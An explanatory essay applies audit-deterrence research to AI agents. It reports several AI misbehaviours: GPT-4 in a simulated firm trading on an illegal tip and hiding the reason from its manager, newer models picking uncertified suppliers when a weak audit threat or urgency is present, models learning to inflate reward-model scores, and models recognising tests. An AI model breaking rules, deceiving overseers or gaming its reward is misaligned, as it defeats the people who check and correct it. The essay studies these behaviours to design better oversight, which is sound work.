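Workplace inspections can also have lasting benefits, though fear of another inspection may not be the reason. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales.

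Both groups had been eligible for an inspection, so the difference measures the effect of being inspected, not of the threat of inspection. Part of that effect may have come from employers fixing hazards that inspectors found. An audit of a software agent can help in the same way when it finds a bug or a badly written instruction.

### When an audit makes compliance worse

Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) found in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* that participants in laboratory tax games tended to evade more immediately after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed that a shell would not land in the same place twice. If each audit is an independent random draw, a recent audit does not change the chance of another.

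There is evidence of a similar effect outside the laboratory. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, studied random audits in Britain and found that people whose returns passed tended to comply less afterwards. These taxpayers may have concluded that another audit was unlikely, or that the auditors missed problems. Advani and colleagues, with a larger set of British audits, found no response among people without errors, so it isn't clear how common this effect is.

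An auditor can reduce the risk by announcing that a check never lowers the chance of the next one. The announcement has to be true. If the client cuts the audit rate after a clean month, operators would be right to expect fewer audits.

More often, the benefits of an audit fade. Zamboni and Litschig describe a study of Puerto Rico by Bobonis and colleagues (2016), in which foreseeable audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run. By the next audits, corruption was the same whether or not the earlier audit had come before an election. They also describe an Indian scheme that monitored nurses' attendance at randomly chosen clinics. Absences fell at first, but by 18 months after it began, the scheme no longer worked because its administrators had undermined it. A trial of a few weeks could miss both problems.

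### Certainty and severity

The deterrence condition allows an auditor to make up for fewer checks with a larger penalty. Research on crime suggests that larger penalties are a poor substitute for frequent checks. Nagin (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

This should make a client cautious about setting a $1 million deposit and checking one segment in a thousand. The expected penalty may be large enough on paper to deter a $1,000 theft, but a dishonest employee at the operator's firm might ignore a 0.1% risk altogether. Nagin's evidence is mostly about crime and policing, though, and a firm that could lose a deposit may calculate more carefully than a burglar. The severity of the penalty can also matter, as it did for the Javanese village heads who faced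 an election.

*Location Matters* (2025), a field experiment with small businesses in Indonesia, distinguishes the believed risk of detection from the true risk in its model of tax evasion. Two businesses with the same chance of detection may behave differently because one is nearer a tax office. The model allows that the nearer business may think detection is less likely. Publishing the purchasing agent's audit rate, along with a way to verify each draw, would make such mistakes less likely.

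### Random audits during training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the certainty or the severity of punishment has more effect on a language model. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The scores are only a rough guide to quality, so the model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. The researchers randomly audited some answers during training. For each audited answer, they replaced the usual score with one from two stronger reward models and subtracted a fine if the original score had been much too high.

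They kept the audit rate multiplied by the size of the fine constant, so that the expected fine for a given overstatement was always the same. If only the average mattered, every combination would work equally well. After training, two other models judged the answers against those from before the training:

| Audit rate | Relative size of fine | How often judges preferred the new answer |
|---|---|---|
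| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small fines worked clearly better than rare large ones. Most of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%, though each figure is an average of only three training runs. When Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without any fine, the result was 68.0%, which suggests that the fines caused much of the improvement.

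The reason probably has little to do with why certainty deters people, since nobody told the model about the audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to how training works, because a rare but enormous penalty lets a few answers dominate an update to the model. This experiment suggests that developers shouldn't use a huge penalty to reduce the number of checks, even though the deterrence condition puts no upper limit on the penalty score.

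They also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer when the reward model scored it much higher than another reward model did. Per audit, these improved the answers about as much as random audits did. But the number of audits was harder to control. The rule was meant to select 5% of answers but ended up selecting 8.2% as the model changed.

All these audits used one model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured answer quality, not theft or other rule-breaking. The experiment is useful evidence about how to train a model, but it can't show how a finished agent will respond when it learns that someone may check its work.

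### Telling an agent that it may be caught

In an early experiment on that question, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then a leading model, trade shares at a simulated firm. Under pressure to improve its results, the model traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It made the illegal trade less often as the risk of being caught rose, but sometimes still made it when the risk was high. That model is now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

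Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, ran a larger test with twelve newer models. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental rule required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

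Some prompts also described the chance of an audit and the fine. The company would keep its saving even if it was caught, so the break-even audit rate is the saving divided by the fine:

| Chance of an audit, as described to the agent | Fine | Break-even audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | $2,400 | 100% |
| Possible | $4,800 | 50% |
| Likely | $7,200 | 33% |

An agent that cared only about the company's average costs would therefore break the rule when an audit was unlikely and probably follow it when one was likely. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this pattern. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no audit, it chose a certified supplier every time. It did so 34% of the time when the prompt added the unlikely audit and small fine, and 100% of the time when the prompt instead added the likely audit and large fine.

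A weak threat made several models less compliant than no threat at all. The effect was often larger when the prompt merely mentioned that the regulation existed instead of commanding the agent to follow it:

| Model | Command, no audit mentioned | Command, unlikely audit | Regulation mentioned, no audit | Regulation mentioned, unlikely audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
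| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

When Okamoto and colleagues added the weak threat to the command, compliance fell in seven of the twelve models and stayed at 100% in the other five. They compare this to a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for extra childcare. A model may likewise treat a rule as binding until the prompt includes the numbers it needs to work out that it would do better by breaking the rule.

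This is a reason not to state a low audit rate in the purchasing agent's instructions. The client can announce the rate to the operator, who has a deposit to lose, and simply tell the agent to use approved suppliers. Telling the agent the rate is less risky if the rate is high enough to make violations unprofitable.

Compliance rose much more when the prompt also mentioned that another company had been fined. Under the weak threat, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit tended to reduce compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models.

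Other pressures could outweigh these effects. Compliance under the weak threat fell to 9% or less in every model when an employee said the purchase was urgent and the prompt mentioned the regulation without separately telling the model to obey the law. A higher audit rate therefore might not have prevented a violation that happened under a tight deadline.

The experiment has important gaps. Okamoto and colleagues used words such as "unlikely" instead of percentages, and they raised the audit risk and the fine together, so the results can't show which mattered. They ran each combination only 25 times, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The fine fell on the company, not the agent, although most penalties for an agent's violations would work that way in practice. Each run involved one purchase and an imaginary audit, so the agents were never actually caught.

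Recent models also show signs of recognising tests more often than earlier ones did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more such signs in that model, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Okamoto and colleagues used a realistic office conversation to make the test harder to recognise. A model that recognises a test might follow a rule because it expects the researchers to be watching, or ignore a fine because nobody will really pay it. The test could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a real audit.

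### An experiment that would settle more

The evidence on AI agents is too thin to set an audit rate. A better experiment would vary the rate and the penalty separately, with real audits. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 for its operator by breaking a rule. Three groups of agents could face these conditions:

| Stated audit rate | Loss if caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 |

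The violation breaks even in all three groups, so an agent that considered only the average outcome would have no reason to behave differently across them. If certainty matters more than severity, violations should be rarest at the 50% audit rate. Three more groups could face the same losses at double the audit rates, to test whether agents respond when a violation becomes unprofitable. A seventh group would be told nothing about audits, to test whether mentioning them does harm.

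Each group would need about 430 runs, or about 3,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 10% to 5%. The researchers should replay every run, because the audited sample alone would miss most violations. Olken's engineers likewise measured every road they could. Replaying all the runs would cost about $6,000 at $2 each.

The researchers could copy the Danish design to separate the effect of the threat of an audit from the effect of having been audited. They would audit a random half of the agents in a first round, then randomly assign new audit rates to both halves. The agents could learn from the first audit only if their memory lasted between rounds, or if somebody retrained them or told them what happened.

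The experiment should also include violations of different sizes. The design of *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a study of dishonesty in people, is a suitable starting point. Participants draw a number from one to six and report it, and the chance of an audit rises from 10% for a report of one to 60% for a report of six. This increase is too slow to deter someone who lies whenever it raises their expected payoff. A participant who drew a one could expect a payoff of 15 for telling the truth, 27.75 for claiming a two and 48.75 for claiming a six. Researchers could test agents under a similar schedule and a steeper one that makes every lie unprofitable, then compare the results.

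The most convincing experiment would take place in ordinary business instead of a staged test. A platform that oversees hundreds of operators could randomly assign them different audit rates for several months, hold payments long enough to reverse any theft, and replay the full logs at the end. Operators would have real money at risk and could change their models, instructions or permissions in response to the audits. Among operators with the same audit rate, the platform could also randomly choose which agents to tell about the rate, which would show whether audits change the agents' behaviour directly or only through the operators.
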